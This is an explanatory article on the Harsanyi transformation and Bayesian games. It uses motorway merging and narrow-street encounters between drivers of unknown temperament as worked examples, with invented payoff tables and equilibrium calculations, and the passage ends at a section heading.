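# The Harsanyi transformation and its use in modelling drivers of unknown type

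## Why is it hard to analyse a game between drivers who do not know each other's motives?

The Harsanyi transformation is a method in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. It converts a game whose players lack some knowledge of one another, such as what another player wants, into one that the standard tools of the theory can analyse. The economist John Harsanyi set it out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. Traffic researchers and designers of automated cars later adopted it because drivers routinely lack this kind of knowledge. For example, a merging driver has to act before finding out whether the driver coming up from behind is courteous or aggressive.

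### One merge as a game

A driver on a slip road wants to enter a motorway, and another car is coming up behind the gap in the lane beside him. The merging driver can merge now or wait for a later gap. The following driver can yield by slowing to keep the gap open, or hold his speed and close it.

In game theory, these two people are the players, and merging, waiting, yielding and holding are their actions. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, judged by that player's own preferences. It need not be selfish. If a driver enjoys letting people in, that enjoyment is part of his payoff. The game is also non-cooperative. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses this term for games in which the players cannot communicate, or can communicate but cannot sign a binding contract. Drivers can flash their headlights at each other, but doing so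 does not commit them to anything.

Suppose the merging driver gets 3 if he merges and the following driver yields, −6 if he merges and the following driver holds speed (hard braking, perhaps a collision), and 0 if he waits. Whatever the merging driver does, a courteous following driver gets 2 more from yielding than from holding speed, and an aggressive one gets 1 more from holding speed than from yielding. Only these differences affect the following driver's choice, so the table gives his worse action a payoff of 0. Each cell lists the merging driver's payoff first.

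| | Courteous driver yields | Courteous driver holds | Aggressive driver yields | Aggressive driver holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge | 3, 2 | −6, 0 | 3, 0 | −6, 1 |
| Wait | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The numbers are invented, and "whatever the merging driver does" is a simplification, because an aggressive driver may well reconsider if a car pulls in front of him. The simplification keeps the arithmetic short, and a later variant of the example drops it.

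A player's best response is the action that gives him the best outcome, taking the other players' actions as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player is playing a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only his own action.

If the merging driver knows that the other driver is courteous, he can expect him to yield, because yielding gives the courteous driver 2 and holding gives him 0 in both rows. The merging driver therefore merges, which gives him 3 rather than the 0 he would get by waiting. Merge-and-yield is the only equilibrium, since in any other cell in that half of the table at least one driver would gain by switching. If the merging driver knows that the other driver is aggressive, he waits, because merging would give him −6 and waiting gives him 0. The only equilibrium is then wait-and-hold.

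The merging driver has the same options and payoffs in both cases, but his best action changes because the other driver's payoffs differ. He therefore needs to know those payoffs to solve the game.

Early game models of merging assumed that a driver knows the other driver's motives. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) criticised earlier traffic studies, many of which looked only at how traffic on the main road affects the merging car. Drivers on the main road react too, and often move over to the next lane to let someone in, which Kita called "giving way". Kita therefore modelled merging as a two-person non-zero-sum game, in which one driver's gain need not be the other's loss. Each driver forecasts the other's action and picks the best one for himself. Kita applied the model to videotaped traffic at an on-ramp.

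Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, credit Kita with bringing game theory to lane changing. They note that most models of this kind assume two players with two strategies each and complete information, meaning that each player knows the other's payoffs. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, also interpret Kita's drivers as knowing each other's payoffs. They call the result a reasonable traffic model but object that it does not address uncertainty about other drivers' actions. Assuming complete information may matter little to an engineer who wants to describe average flow at a ramp, but a driver merging from the ramp has to guess the payoffs that the model assumes he knows.

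### An unseen move and an unknown rule

Two different kinds of ignorance are at work in this merge, and the names for them are easy to mix up.

The first kind appears when the game is drawn as a tree. At the root, the following driver chooses between two branches, yielding and holding. The merging driver chooses at the end of each branch, and the payoffs are at the four tips. But the merging driver must commit before he can tell whether the other car is slowing, so he does not know which branch he is on. Game theorists draw a dashed line between his two decision points and call the pair an information set, meaning a set of points that a player cannot tell apart when he has to move. He must have the same actions available at every point in the set, since he could otherwise work out where he was.

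A game has imperfect information if some player has not seen every earlier move. Chess has perfect information because both players see the whole board. In the survey *Operational Research* (2023), the standard example of imperfect information is a market where each firm sets its output without knowing its competitors' choices.

Imperfect information did not harm the merging driver in the two cases above. He could not see the courteous driver yield, but he knew his payoffs and could work out from them that the other driver would yield.

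If the following driver's temperament is hidden, the merging driver knows that one half of the table describes his situation but not which half. This is incomplete information, which Harsanyi distinguished from imperfect information in a footnote on the fifth page of his 1967 paper. Information is incomplete when players lack knowledge of the rules of the game, and imperfect when they lack knowledge of earlier moves, whether their own, other players' or those of chance. Harsanyi also noted there that theorists had already discussed games with imperfect information at length but had hardly discussed games with incomplete information. Students now learn a shorter version, given in lecture notes titled *Bayesian Games*, in which incomplete information is uncertainty about payoffs and imperfect information is uncertainty about previous actions.

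A poker player cannot see his opponent's cards, so his information is imperfect. It is still complete, because he knows what is in the deck, how likely each hand is, and which hand beats which. The merging driver's information is incomplete, because he does not know what kinds of driver there are or how common each kind is.

Harsanyi lists three things that a player may not know about the rules of the game: what physical result a given set of actions will produce, how much each player values that result, and which actions are open to each player. On the slip road these might be how well the other car's brakes work, how much its driver minds slowing down, and whether he has room to move over a lane. All three can be treated as ignorance about payoffs. A payoff is the value a player puts on the result of everybody's actions, so not knowing the result or its value means not knowing the payoff.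 If a driver has no room to change lanes, we can write the game as though he could, but at a payoff so low that he never would. A merging driver who does not know whether the other can move over is then uncertain about the other's payoffs. The analysis therefore needs to cover only hidden payoffs and hidden beliefs about payoffs, which are harder to deal with.

### Putting a probability on it

The obvious thing to do with an unknown is to put odds on it. Harsanyi assumes that every player does this. Each one assigns subjective probabilities to whatever he does not know, and then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. He calls this assumption the Bayesian hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, whose rule tells a person how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in:

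P(courteous, given the evidence) = P(evidence, given courteous) × P(courteous) ÷ P(evidence)

To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose that 60 of every 100 following drivers on this road are courteous and 40 are aggressive. Before looking in his mirror, the merging driver should put the probability of "courteous" at 0.6. Suppose also that 80 per cent of courteous drivers keep a long distance from the car in front, but only 30 per cent of aggressive drivers do. Then 48 courteous drivers and 12 aggressive drivers keep a long distance. If the merging driver sees a long distance, the car behind the gap is one of those 60, so his probability of "courteous" rises to 48 ÷ 60, or 0.8. If he sees a short distance, the car is one of the other 40, of whom 12 are courteous, so his probability falls to 12 ÷ 40, or 0.3.

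In the merge game as the table gives it, the merging driver needs only one such number. The following driver's choice depends only on his own temperament, so his beliefs about the car on the ramp do not matter. This is the simplification mentioned earlier, and it does not hold in most encounters on the road.

### The regress

In a modified version of the example, the following driver cares what the merging driver does. He would rather brake if the other car merges and hold his speed if it waits. The merging driver now also has a private motive. He may be relaxed and lose nothing by waiting, or he may be late for a flight and lose 8. If he is late, he will merge even against a car that holds its speed, because −6 is better than −8. If he is relaxed, he will merge only if he expects the other driver to yield.

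The following driver must estimate how likely it is that the driver merging from the ramp is in a hurry. If he thinks it likely, he will brake. But then a relaxed merging driver also has a reason to go, provided he thinks the following driver believes he is in a hurry. A careful following driver realises that a relaxed driver might do this, so he must also estimate what the merging driver believes about his first estimate. The merging driver must then form a belief about this second estimate, and each new belief gives the other driver another one to estimate.

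Harsanyi called a player's belief about the other's payoffs a first-order expectation, and his belief about the other's first-order expectation a second-order expectation, and so on without end. Replacing each expectation with a probability distribution, as the Bayesian hypothesis requires, makes every step well defined, but the sequence is still infinite. If the merging driver is either hurried or relaxed, the following driver's first-order belief is a single number between 0 and 1. The merging driver does not know that number, so his second-order belief is a distribution over its possible values. The following driver's third-order belief is a distribution over distributions of that kind. Robert Aumann, a mathematician, had shown how to overcome the technical problems these distributions raise, but Harsanyi judged that any model built this way would stay "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

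The analysis gets harder with more drivers. In a game with *n* players, each must form *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones. With four cars around the ramp, each driver must form three first-order and nine second-order expectations, and third-order ones add to the total.

Stopping the reasoning at the second or third step is an awkward way to solve the game, though it may describe how drivers actually think. If both drivers stop at the same depth, each is reasoning about an opponent who stops one step sooner, so both are wrong about the person they face.

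The same problem arises outside traffic. Harsanyi's own example is a price war between two firms that do not know each other's costs or financial resources. Each firm has some idea of the other's position, but does not know how accurately the other firm has judged it in return. This uncertainty starts the same regress as not knowing whether the other driver is in a hurry does on the ramp.

Kita and Tanimoto (2000), a Japanese-language study of how drivers understand traffic rules, looked at roundabouts in Japan, where they were rare. Roundabouts had no special priority rule there, so the general rule applied and the entering car had priority. Few people seemed to know this, and only five of the 63 engineering students who answered a questionnaire got it right. The researchers also filmed 113 encounters at a roundabout in the city of Tottori in which two cars would have collided if both had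 kept going at the same speed. Both drivers gave way in 18 of these encounters, and both drove on in 7. Some of those 25 failures may have been misjudgements of speed, but the same pattern would appear if each driver felt sure of the rule and could not tell what the other took it to be. Kita and Tanimoto therefore dropped the assumption that drivers know each other's payoffs and modelled the encounter as a game of incomplete information.

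Harsanyi thought the regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress, and he called game theory's near-total restriction to complete information at the time "a major analytical deficiency". He avoided the sequence of expectations by building a different game, in which a single probability distribution known to all the players replaces the whole sequence.

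## How does the Harsanyi transformation work, step by step?

Harsanyi starts from a game of incomplete information, G, and builds a second game, G*, whose rules every player knows. The general construction is easier to follow using the slip-road merge as an example, because its G* is small enough to describe completely.

### The merge game with a lottery at the start

The tree of G* begins with a move by Nature, a fictitious player that moves at random and has no payoffs. Nature makes the following driver courteous with probability 0.6 and aggressive with probability 0.4, the same invented shares as before. The following driver learns the result, so he has one decision point on each of Nature's two branches, where he can yield or hold his speed. The merging driver then merges or waits at the end of each of the four resulting branches, which gives eight outcomes, whose payoffs are the eight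 cells of the earlier table. For example, if the following driver is aggressive and holds his speed while the merging driver merges, the merging driver gets −6 and the following driver gets 1.

The merging driver has seen neither Nature's draw nor the following driver's move, so a dashed line joins his four decision points into a single information set. He has to pick the same action at all four.

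*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* applies the same construction to any two-player situation in which only one player knows which game they are playing. Nature chooses the game, the informed player sees the choice and moves, and the other player then moves without having seen Nature's choice or the informed player's move. The textbook calls this conversion of the situation into a game tree the "Harsanyi transformation".

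The transformation turns the merging driver's uncertainty about a rule of the game into uncertainty about a move. In G*, he knows the two possible temperaments, what each would get from every outcome, and how likely each is. He has not seen which one was drawn, so, like the poker player, he has complete but imperfect information.

In reality, the following driver was courteous or aggressive long before he came near the ramp, and no lottery determined which. Harsanyi therefore has to argue that a driver in the real situation should choose as he would in the game with the lottery, and he devotes most of Part I of his paper to doing so.

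### Turning every unknown into an unknown payoff

The first step uses the very low payoff mentioned earlier to remove uncertainty about which actions a player has. Suppose the following driver may have a third option, which is to speed up and get past before the other car reaches the lane. An aggressive driver in a powerful car gets 2 from doing this and 1 from holding his speed, while an aggressive driver in a heavily loaded van cannot do it. The modeller still includes the option for the van driver, but gives him a payoff of −1,000 for it, whatever the merging driver does. Since his other options give him 0 and 1, he never chooses this one and behaves exactly as if he lacked it. The merging driver now knows all three options and is unsure only whether the payoff from speeding up is 2 or −1,000.

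This works only if each player's list of options is long enough, so Harsanyi includes every option that anyone in the game thinks that player might have. All the players can then know all the lists, and any disagreement about what is possible becomes a disagreement about payoffs.

Some unknowns fit under more than one heading, depending on how the modeller defines an action. Suppose the merging driver does not know how good the other car's brakes are. If the other driver's action is "brake as hard as you can", its result is uncertain, but if it is "stop within 40 metres", it may not be available. Harsanyi's example is an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. The effect of the enemy firing half its guns is unknown, while firing a stated number may be impossible. The modeller can use either definition, since both lead to uncertainty about payoffs.

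A player's ignorance of what another player knows can be treated as doubt about which strategies the other player has available. Suppose roadworks have shortened the slip road and the merging driver does not know whether the following driver is aware of this. A following driver who is aware can use the rule "yield if the slip road is about to end, and otherwise hold". One who is unaware cannot, because he cannot tell which half of the rule applies. The merging driver is therefore unsure whether the other driver has this strategy available, and the −1,000 device can represent this uncertainty.

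The device depends on the players being rational, however. In *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, Stuart and Hu (2002) observe that it also appears to need common belief in rationality: all the players are rational, all believe that they are, all believe that they all believe it, and so on. They prove that without this common belief, conclusions about the original game do not necessarily carry over to the rewritten one. For example, if the merging driver thinks that a few drivers ignore their payoffs, then in the rewritten game he has to allow for the van surging past at a speed its engine cannot reach. Stuart and Hu also show how to fix the problem with a more detailed model of the players' beliefs. Anyone who assumes rational drivers throughout can ignore the problem, but it matters for models that include reckless or confused drivers.

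### What goes into a type

Once only payoffs are unknown, Harsanyi sorts the unknown quantities by who knows them. Some may be unknown to every player, such as whether the road surface is slippery. Each player averages over these quantities using his own beliefs. If a merge against a car that holds its speed is worth −4 on a good surface and −12 on a slippery one, and the merging driver puts the chance of a slippery surface at one quarter, his payoff is ¾ × (−4) + ¼ × (−12) = −6. The −6 in the table could be such an average, in which case the model does not need to include the surface separately.

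The remaining information is known to some players but not others. Harsanyi collects each player's share of it into a list of numbers, which he calls player *i*'s attribute vector, *c*ᵢ. A quantity that two players know and a third does not goes into both of their vectors. Each possible value of a player's vector is a possible type of that player. Every player knows his own type but generally does not know the others' types.

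The first part of the vector holds what the player privately knows about payoffs, such as how much he minds slowing down. The second describes any of his beliefs that the other players do not know. A type includes beliefs because drivers with the same preferences can believe different things and act differently as a result. In the earlier mirror example, the merging driver gives "courteous" a probability of 0.8, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on whether he saw a long distance, saw a short one or did not look. The payoffs are the same in all three cases. The following driver may not know which case applies, and when his own best action depends on what the merging driver will do, he needs to treat the three cases as separate types.

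Harsanyi's example of a price war between two firms has the same structure. He represents it with four chance events, two for each firm. One determines the firm's costs and financial resources, and the other determines how much it learns about its rival. Each firm sees the results of only its own two events, but both know the probability of every combination of results.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes a type as a player's "tastes and thoughts". He also warns that economic models often leave unclear whether types represent only private information or also differences in belief. The word "aggressive" is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean that a driver dislikes giving way or that he expects everyone else to give way to him. A modeller has to decide which. In the merge game so far, "aggressive" refers only to payoffs.

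### One lottery in place of endless beliefs

Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, uses a die to show how a single lottery can generate beliefs about beliefs. Two gamblers bet on whether a die in another room shows a high number (4, 5 or 6) or a low one. Before they bet, the first gambler learns only whether the number is odd or even, and the second learns only whether it is prime. Suppose the number is 2. The first gambler hears "even" and gives 2, 4 and 6 a 1/3 chance each. She can also work out what the second gambler may be thinking. There is a 1/3 chance that he heard "prime", in which case he gives "high" a 1/3 chance, and a 2/3 chance that he heard "not prime", in which case he gives "high" a 2/3 chance. She can then work out his beliefs about her beliefs, and so on indefinitely, because both know how the die and the messages work.

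Statisticians already knew models like this, and the economist William Vickrey had used one to study auctions. According to Gul, Harsanyi contributed the argument that these models are perfectly general. Any situation in which players know different things can be described as if the players, like the gamblers, had received their private messages but not yet seen the result. Mertens and Zamir (1985) and Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) later formalised this argument.

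Harsanyi starts with the players' beliefs and looks for a lottery that would have produced them. He works in this direction because drivers, unlike Gul's gamblers, have no die from which to derive their beliefs.

To see how this works when both drivers have something to hide, let the merging driver be hurried or relaxed and the following driver courteous or aggressive. Suppose they hold these beliefs:

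- A hurried merging driver puts "courteous" at 1/2, and a relaxed one puts it at 2/3.
- A courteous following driver puts "hurried" at 1/3, and an aggressive one puts it at 1/2.

Harsanyi writes the merging driver's beliefs as R₁ and the following driver's as R₂. They are subjective, and nothing in G explains where they came from. In G* a single distribution, R*, replaces them both. It gives the probability that Nature draws each pair of types, and in this example it looks like this:

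| | Courteous following driver | Aggressive following driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried merging driver | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Relaxed merging driver | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A hurried merging driver knows that he is in the top row, which has a total probability of 0.4. The cell in that row with a courteous following driver has probability 0.2, so he puts the chance that the other driver is courteous at 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 1/2. A relaxed merging driver puts it at 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2/3. A courteous following driver knows that he is in the left-hand column and puts the chance that the merging driver is hurried at 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 1/3. An aggressive following driver puts it at 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 1/2. These are the four beliefs the drivers started with.

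Harsanyi defines two games as Bayes-equivalent if they have the same actions, types and payoff functions, and if for every player *i*

R*ᵢ*(the others' types, given *i*'s type) = R*(the others' types, given *i*'s type).

The left-hand side is what the player believes in G. The right-hand side is what he would work out in G* after learning his own type, by the division in the last paragraph. Written out as lists, the two games differ only in their last entry:

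G = {actions; types; payoff functions; R₁, …, Rₙ}

G* = {actions; types; payoff functions; R*}

A game in the form of G* is a Bayesian game, and R* is its prior. Part I covers only games that have a suitable R*. Harsanyi addresses when one exists in Part III.

The four numbers in the table also determine the whole regress of beliefs about beliefs. A hurried merging driver thinks the following driver is equally likely to be courteous, and so to put the probability of "hurried" at 1/3, or aggressive, and so to put it at 1/2. This is the hurried driver's second-order belief. A courteous following driver thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he is facing someone with that second-order belief, and a 2/3 chance that he is facing a relaxed driver, who thinks the following driver is twice as likely to put "hurried" at 1/3 as at 1/2. Anyone who wants higher-order beliefs can calculate them, and Battigalli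 gives the general recipe, but nobody has to write the sequence down to analyse the game.

The calculation can always be taken a step further because each player is assumed to know which payoffs and beliefs go with each type, even if he doesn't know another player's type. He also takes it that everyone else knows this. Battigalli states the corresponding assumption explicitly, that the situation the model describes is true and the players commonly believe it. If a following driver wonders both whether the other driver is hurried and what hurried drivers believe about people like him, the two-row table cannot represent his doubt. The modeller has to split "hurried" into several types, such as hurried drivers who expect courtesy and hurried drivers who don't, and then assume that everyone knows the larger table.

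### Why the two games should be played alike

Harsanyi postulates that a player will use the same decision rule in G and G* if the two games are Bayes-equivalent for him. The postulate is needed because the definition of Bayes-equivalence only requires numbers to match, which does not by itself imply that anyone would act the same way in both games.

The postulate rests on the Bayesian hypothesis. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, Harsanyi takes a subjective probability to be one revealed by a person's choices. He takes an objective probability to be a long-run frequency, such as an umpire with good records could establish. A merging driver in G may have only a hunch that 60 per cent of following drivers are courteous. In G* he knows that the lottery has a 60 per cent chance of producing a courteous one. If he maximises his expected payoff, he uses the 60 per cent in the same way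 in both calculations, so he chooses the same action.

Anyone who rejects the hypothesis has no reason to accept the postulate. A driver might merge when the odds are known to be 60 per cent but wait when 60 per cent is only his own guess. Such a driver treats G and G* differently, so an analysis of G* may mispredict his behaviour in G.

The equivalence holds for only one player at a time, whom Harsanyi calls player *j*. The game G is the situation as *j* sees it. Its payoff functions and its R₁, …, Rₙ are the ones that *j* thinks all the players know, and another player may see things differently. Suppose the merging driver believes everyone on the road agrees that 60 drivers in 100 are courteous, while the following driver believes everyone agrees on 90. Each can construct a G* that is Bayes-equivalent to the game he thinks he is in. The merging driver's G* is enough to predict what the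 merging driver will do, because he acts on his own view of the situation. To predict what the following driver will do, the modeller would also have to check that the equivalence still holds with the payoffs and beliefs that the following driver has in mind.

### Three ways to read the lottery

Harsanyi gives three interpretations of the lottery. The players' information and the probability of every event are the same in all three, and so are the payoffs, except for a change of scale in the last. He regards the interpretations as essentially equivalent but thinks each has a drawback.

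Harsanyi calls the basic account the random-vector model. The same two people play the game every time, and Nature draws a type for each of them after the game begins. This is unrealistic, because each player seems to exist for a while, however short, without knowing his own type. The following driver would arrive at the ramp not yet knowing whether he minds letting people in. This does little harm as long as he chooses his action after he finds out. It causes trouble when a theorist rewrites the game as a choice between complete plans that specify an action for every type. With two actions and two types, the following driver has four such plans: always yield, always hold, yield only if courteous, or yield only if aggressive. Saying that he chooses among them suggests that he does so before he knows his type. Harsanyi warns that careless use of this form of the game can give counterintuitive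 answers.

Battigalli calls the draw "only a metaphor". To find an equilibrium, game theorists treat players as if they started out equally ignorant and then discovered who they are, without claiming that this actually happens.

In the prior-lottery model, chance selects the people themselves. The lottery picks one person from a population of possible merging drivers and one from a population of possible following drivers, each containing every type. Real merges happen in much the same way, since traffic brings together two people who have each been the way they are for years. Harsanyi considers this model the best picture of the real social process. He describes it as the view of an outside observer who knows what the players know in common but none of their private information. At the ramp, such an observer could say how often each pairing of drivers occurs, but not which pairing will come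 next.

The two selections need not be independent. In the table above, a hurried merging driver meets an aggressive following driver half the time, while a relaxed merging driver meets one only a third of the time, perhaps because people are both more hurried and more aggressive at rush hour. Strictly speaking, the lottery therefore has to draw drivers in pairs. The populations are also hypothetical, and R* does not have to be a traffic count. Gul makes a similar point about the economist Michael Spence, who struggled to interpret the probabilities in his well-known work on job-market signalling, which he did without knowing of Harsanyi's papers. Harsanyi's framework allows the probabilities to be read as frequencies in a population but does not require it.

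The drawback of the prior-lottery model is that it is not formally a game. The definition of a game requires the players' identities to be fixed before any move, including a chance move, but in this model a chance move decides who the players are.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten privately suggested the posterior-lottery model to Harsanyi. It makes every type a separate player. In the original merge game, where only the following driver's temperament is hidden, there are three players: the merging driver, a courteous following driver and an aggressive following driver. All three choose an action. A lottery then puts one of the two following drivers on the road, the courteous one with probability 0.6 and the aggressive one with probability 0.4. The driver who is left out gets a payoff of 0.

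The chance of being left out lowers the following drivers' expected payoffs. The courteous driver now expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from yielding instead of 2, and the aggressive driver expects 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from holding instead of 1. Each still prefers the same action as before, since multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change their order. A modeller can recover the original figures by dividing each driver's payoffs by that driver's probability of selection.

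The drawback of Selten's game is that it adds fictitious players. If player *i* has *k*ᵢ possible types, the game has *k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ players instead of *n*. That means one extra player in the simple merge and two extra when both drivers have two types. Four cars with three types each would need 12 players, eight of them fictitious. The advantage is that every player knows his own type from the start, so nobody has to plan for a temperament he does not have. Selten's construction can also be used when the players' beliefs do not fit any single R*. Harsanyi adds that it differs from the prior-lottery model because the inactive drivers count as players too, not really because of the timing of the lottery. Selten's players could just as well choose after the draw, provided that they did not learn which types they were facing.

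### The uncertainty is still there

After the transformation, the merging driver still does not know whether the other driver is courteous. The transformation represents his uncertainty as a chance move with known odds whose result he has not seen. It does not correct those odds if they are wrong.

In one respect, G* contains less information than the description it replaces. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* notes that after the transformation one can no longer tell which state is the true one. If the following driver at the ramp is in fact courteous, a full account of the encounter would include that fact, but the tree has a courteous branch and an aggressive branch without marking which is real. This doesn't affect the merging driver, because he never had the information. A researcher who wants to predict this particular encounter has to add it back.

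The mathematics is also the same whether the lottery took place or the modeller made it up. Battigalli points out that the same structure can represent players who do not know the rules of their game and players who have seen different parts of an actual chance move, and he considers this difference in interpretation important. Card players can count the deck and agree on the odds before the deal, but two drivers at a ramp have nothing comparable to count, so the 0.6 in the merge game has to be somebody's estimate.

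Harsanyi calls the construction of G* only a partial answer to the analytical problem. The theorist still has to decide what counts as a solution to G*, and Harsanyi expected many of these new games to have unfamiliar forms for which nobody had yet proposed a solution concept. But because every player in G* knows the rules, theorists could at least use the standard methods of game theory to look for one.

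## What should each driver do in the transformed game?

Harsanyi solves G* by looking for a Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a complete plan that assigns an action to each of his possible types, such as "yield if courteous, hold if aggressive". Harsanyi calls this a normalized strategy. A player with *m* actions and *k* types has *m*ᵏ such plans, so a driver with three actions and four types would have 81.

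The driver at the ramp has only one temperament, but what he would do with another still matters because the merging driver does not know which temperament he is facing, and his expected payoff depends on what each kind of driver would do. The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* add that a player also has to consider what he would have done as a different type. If following drivers slow down because many merging drivers are in a hurry, a relaxed merging driver benefits from what the hurried ones do.

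### No type wants to change its action

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any player expects to gain by changing its own action. Write *t*ᵢ for player *i*'s type, *t*₋ᵢ for the other players' types, *s*ᵢ for player *i*'s rule and *u*ᵢ for his payoff. The condition is that for every player *i*, every type *t*ᵢ and every alternative action *a*ᵢ,

Σ R*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ R*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ)

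Both sums run over all the types the other players might have. The left-hand side is what type *t*ᵢ expects from following his rule, and the right-hand side is what he expects from doing *a*ᵢ instead. The other players' actions, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ), change from term to term because different types act differently.

A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that this condition applies even to types that Nature never draws. If aggressive drivers had a prior probability of zero, an ordinary Nash equilibrium of G* would let the rule assign them any action, because their action would never affect anyone's expected payoff. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium would still require them to hold their speed.

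Harsanyi (1968) shows in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that any Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game yields a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. This holds when a single prior can produce all the players' beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, call this result "Harsanyi's theorem" and say it lies behind most models of games with incomplete information.

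The result depends on a link between planning ahead and deciding on the spot. Before he knows his type, a player would want the rule with the highest payoff averaged over all his types. Once he knows it, he cares only about the payoff of the type he has. Harsanyi shows that a rule that is best in the first sense is also best in the second, except perhaps for a set of types with probability zero. The following driver's four rules illustrate this, with 60 per cent of drivers courteous as before:

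| Rule | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Always yield | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| Always hold | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Yield only if courteous | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 |
| Yield only if aggressive | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The best rule assigns each type the action he would have chosen for himself. The average has one term for each type, so a better action for one type raises the average without changing the other terms.

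Harsanyi's warning about planning ahead does not affect the merge game. His counterexample in Part II is a cooperative game, whose players can make binding agreements, but only after they know their types.

An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many players, actions and types, and players can choose at random. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* credits Harsanyi's types with making this easy to see, because they turn the Bayesian game into an ordinary game, which was already known to have a Nash equilibrium. This result doesn't cover games where types can take any value in a range, so a modeller may have to establish existence separately, for example by finding an equilibrium directly.

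### Solving the merge game

Let *p* be the probability that the following driver is aggressive and so holds his speed. Merging is then worth

(1 − *p*) × 3 + *p* × (−6) = 3 − 9*p*

and waiting is worth 0. The merging driver should merge if *p* is below 1/3 and wait if it is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 he does equally well either way.

In equilibrium, courteous drivers yield, aggressive drivers hold their speed, and the merging driver waits, because merging is worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 on average when 40 in every 100 drivers are aggressive. In 60 encounters out of 100, he waits for someone who would have let him in. If he could see temperaments, he would gain 3 in each of those encounters, so the hidden information lowers his average payoff by 1.8 even though he makes no mistake.

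The glance in the mirror described earlier recovers some of this. If the car behind is keeping a long distance from the car in front of it, *p* falls to 0.2 and merging is worth 1.2. If the distance is short, *p* rises to 0.7 and merging is worth −3.3. His best rule is therefore to merge if the distance is long and wait if it is short. He sees a long distance 60 per cent of the time, so the rule is worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 per encounter, two-fifths of the 1.8 he would gain from seeing temperaments directly.

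The threshold of 1/3 comes from the payoffs. If a successful merge gains *g* and a failed one loses *L*, the merging driver should merge when *p* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*). If the loss were 60 instead of 6, the threshold would be 3/63, a little under 5 per cent. A modeller who misjudges the loss from a failed merge can get the wrong answer even when they know the exact proportion of aggressive drivers.

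### The average driver does not exist

Replacing the two kinds of following driver with one average driver makes merging look better than it is. On average, yielding is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to a following driver and holding is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the average driver prefers yielding by 0.8 and yields. A planner who relied on this average driver would tell the merging driver to merge and expect him to gain 3. But he would lose 0.6 on average, because 40 per cent of the drivers he meets hold their speed.

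The planner has averaged the payoffs and then worked out the action. The equilibrium condition requires working out what each type does before averaging the merging driver's own payoff over the types. The order matters because a driver's action does not change gradually with his preferences, so averaging first turns the average driver's mild preference for yielding into a certainty that he will yield.

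Averaging over the road's condition was harmless in the earlier slippery-road example because no driver knew it, so no driver's action depended on it. Averaging over temperament is different because the following driver knows his own temperament and acts on it.

For other values of *p*, the average driver yields when 2(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, or when *p* is below 2/3. The shortcut therefore gives the wrong advice whenever *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3. Below 1/3, its advice to merge is correct, but it overstates the driver's gain. At *p* = 0.3, for example, the planner's estimate is 3 and the true figure is 0.3.

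### Two drivers at a narrow gap

The merge game is easy to solve because each following driver has one action that is best whatever happens. In the next example, neither driver has such an action.

Two cars approach each other on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass. Each driver can go or yield, and must decide before seeing what the other does. A driver who yields gets 0. If both go, they block each other or collide, and each gets −1. A driver who goes while the other yields gets *t*, his type, which measures how much passing first is worth to him. Each driver knows only his own type. The types are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is equally likely.

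If the other driver goes with probability *q*, going is worth (1 − *q*)*t* − *q*. This rises with *t*, so a driver's best rule is always a cutoff: go if *t* is above some level and yield if it is below. Suppose both drivers use the same cutoff, *c*. Since *t* is uniform between 0 and 1, the other driver yields with probability *c* and goes with probability 1 − *c*. A driver whose *t* is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between going and yielding:

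*c* × *c* − (1 − *c*) = 0, or *c*² + *c* − 1 = 0

The positive solution is *c* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A driver with *t* = 0.8 expects 0.618 × 0.8 − 0.382 = 0.112 from going, so he goes. A driver with *t* = 0.5 expects −0.073, so he yields.

Each driver goes with probability 0.382, so both go with probability 0.382², or about 0.146. Both yield about 38 per cent of the time and sit waiting for each other, and exactly one goes about 47 per cent of the time. Before a driver learns his own *t*, his expected payoff is only about 0.045, because collisions cancel most of the gains.

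### One driver always goes

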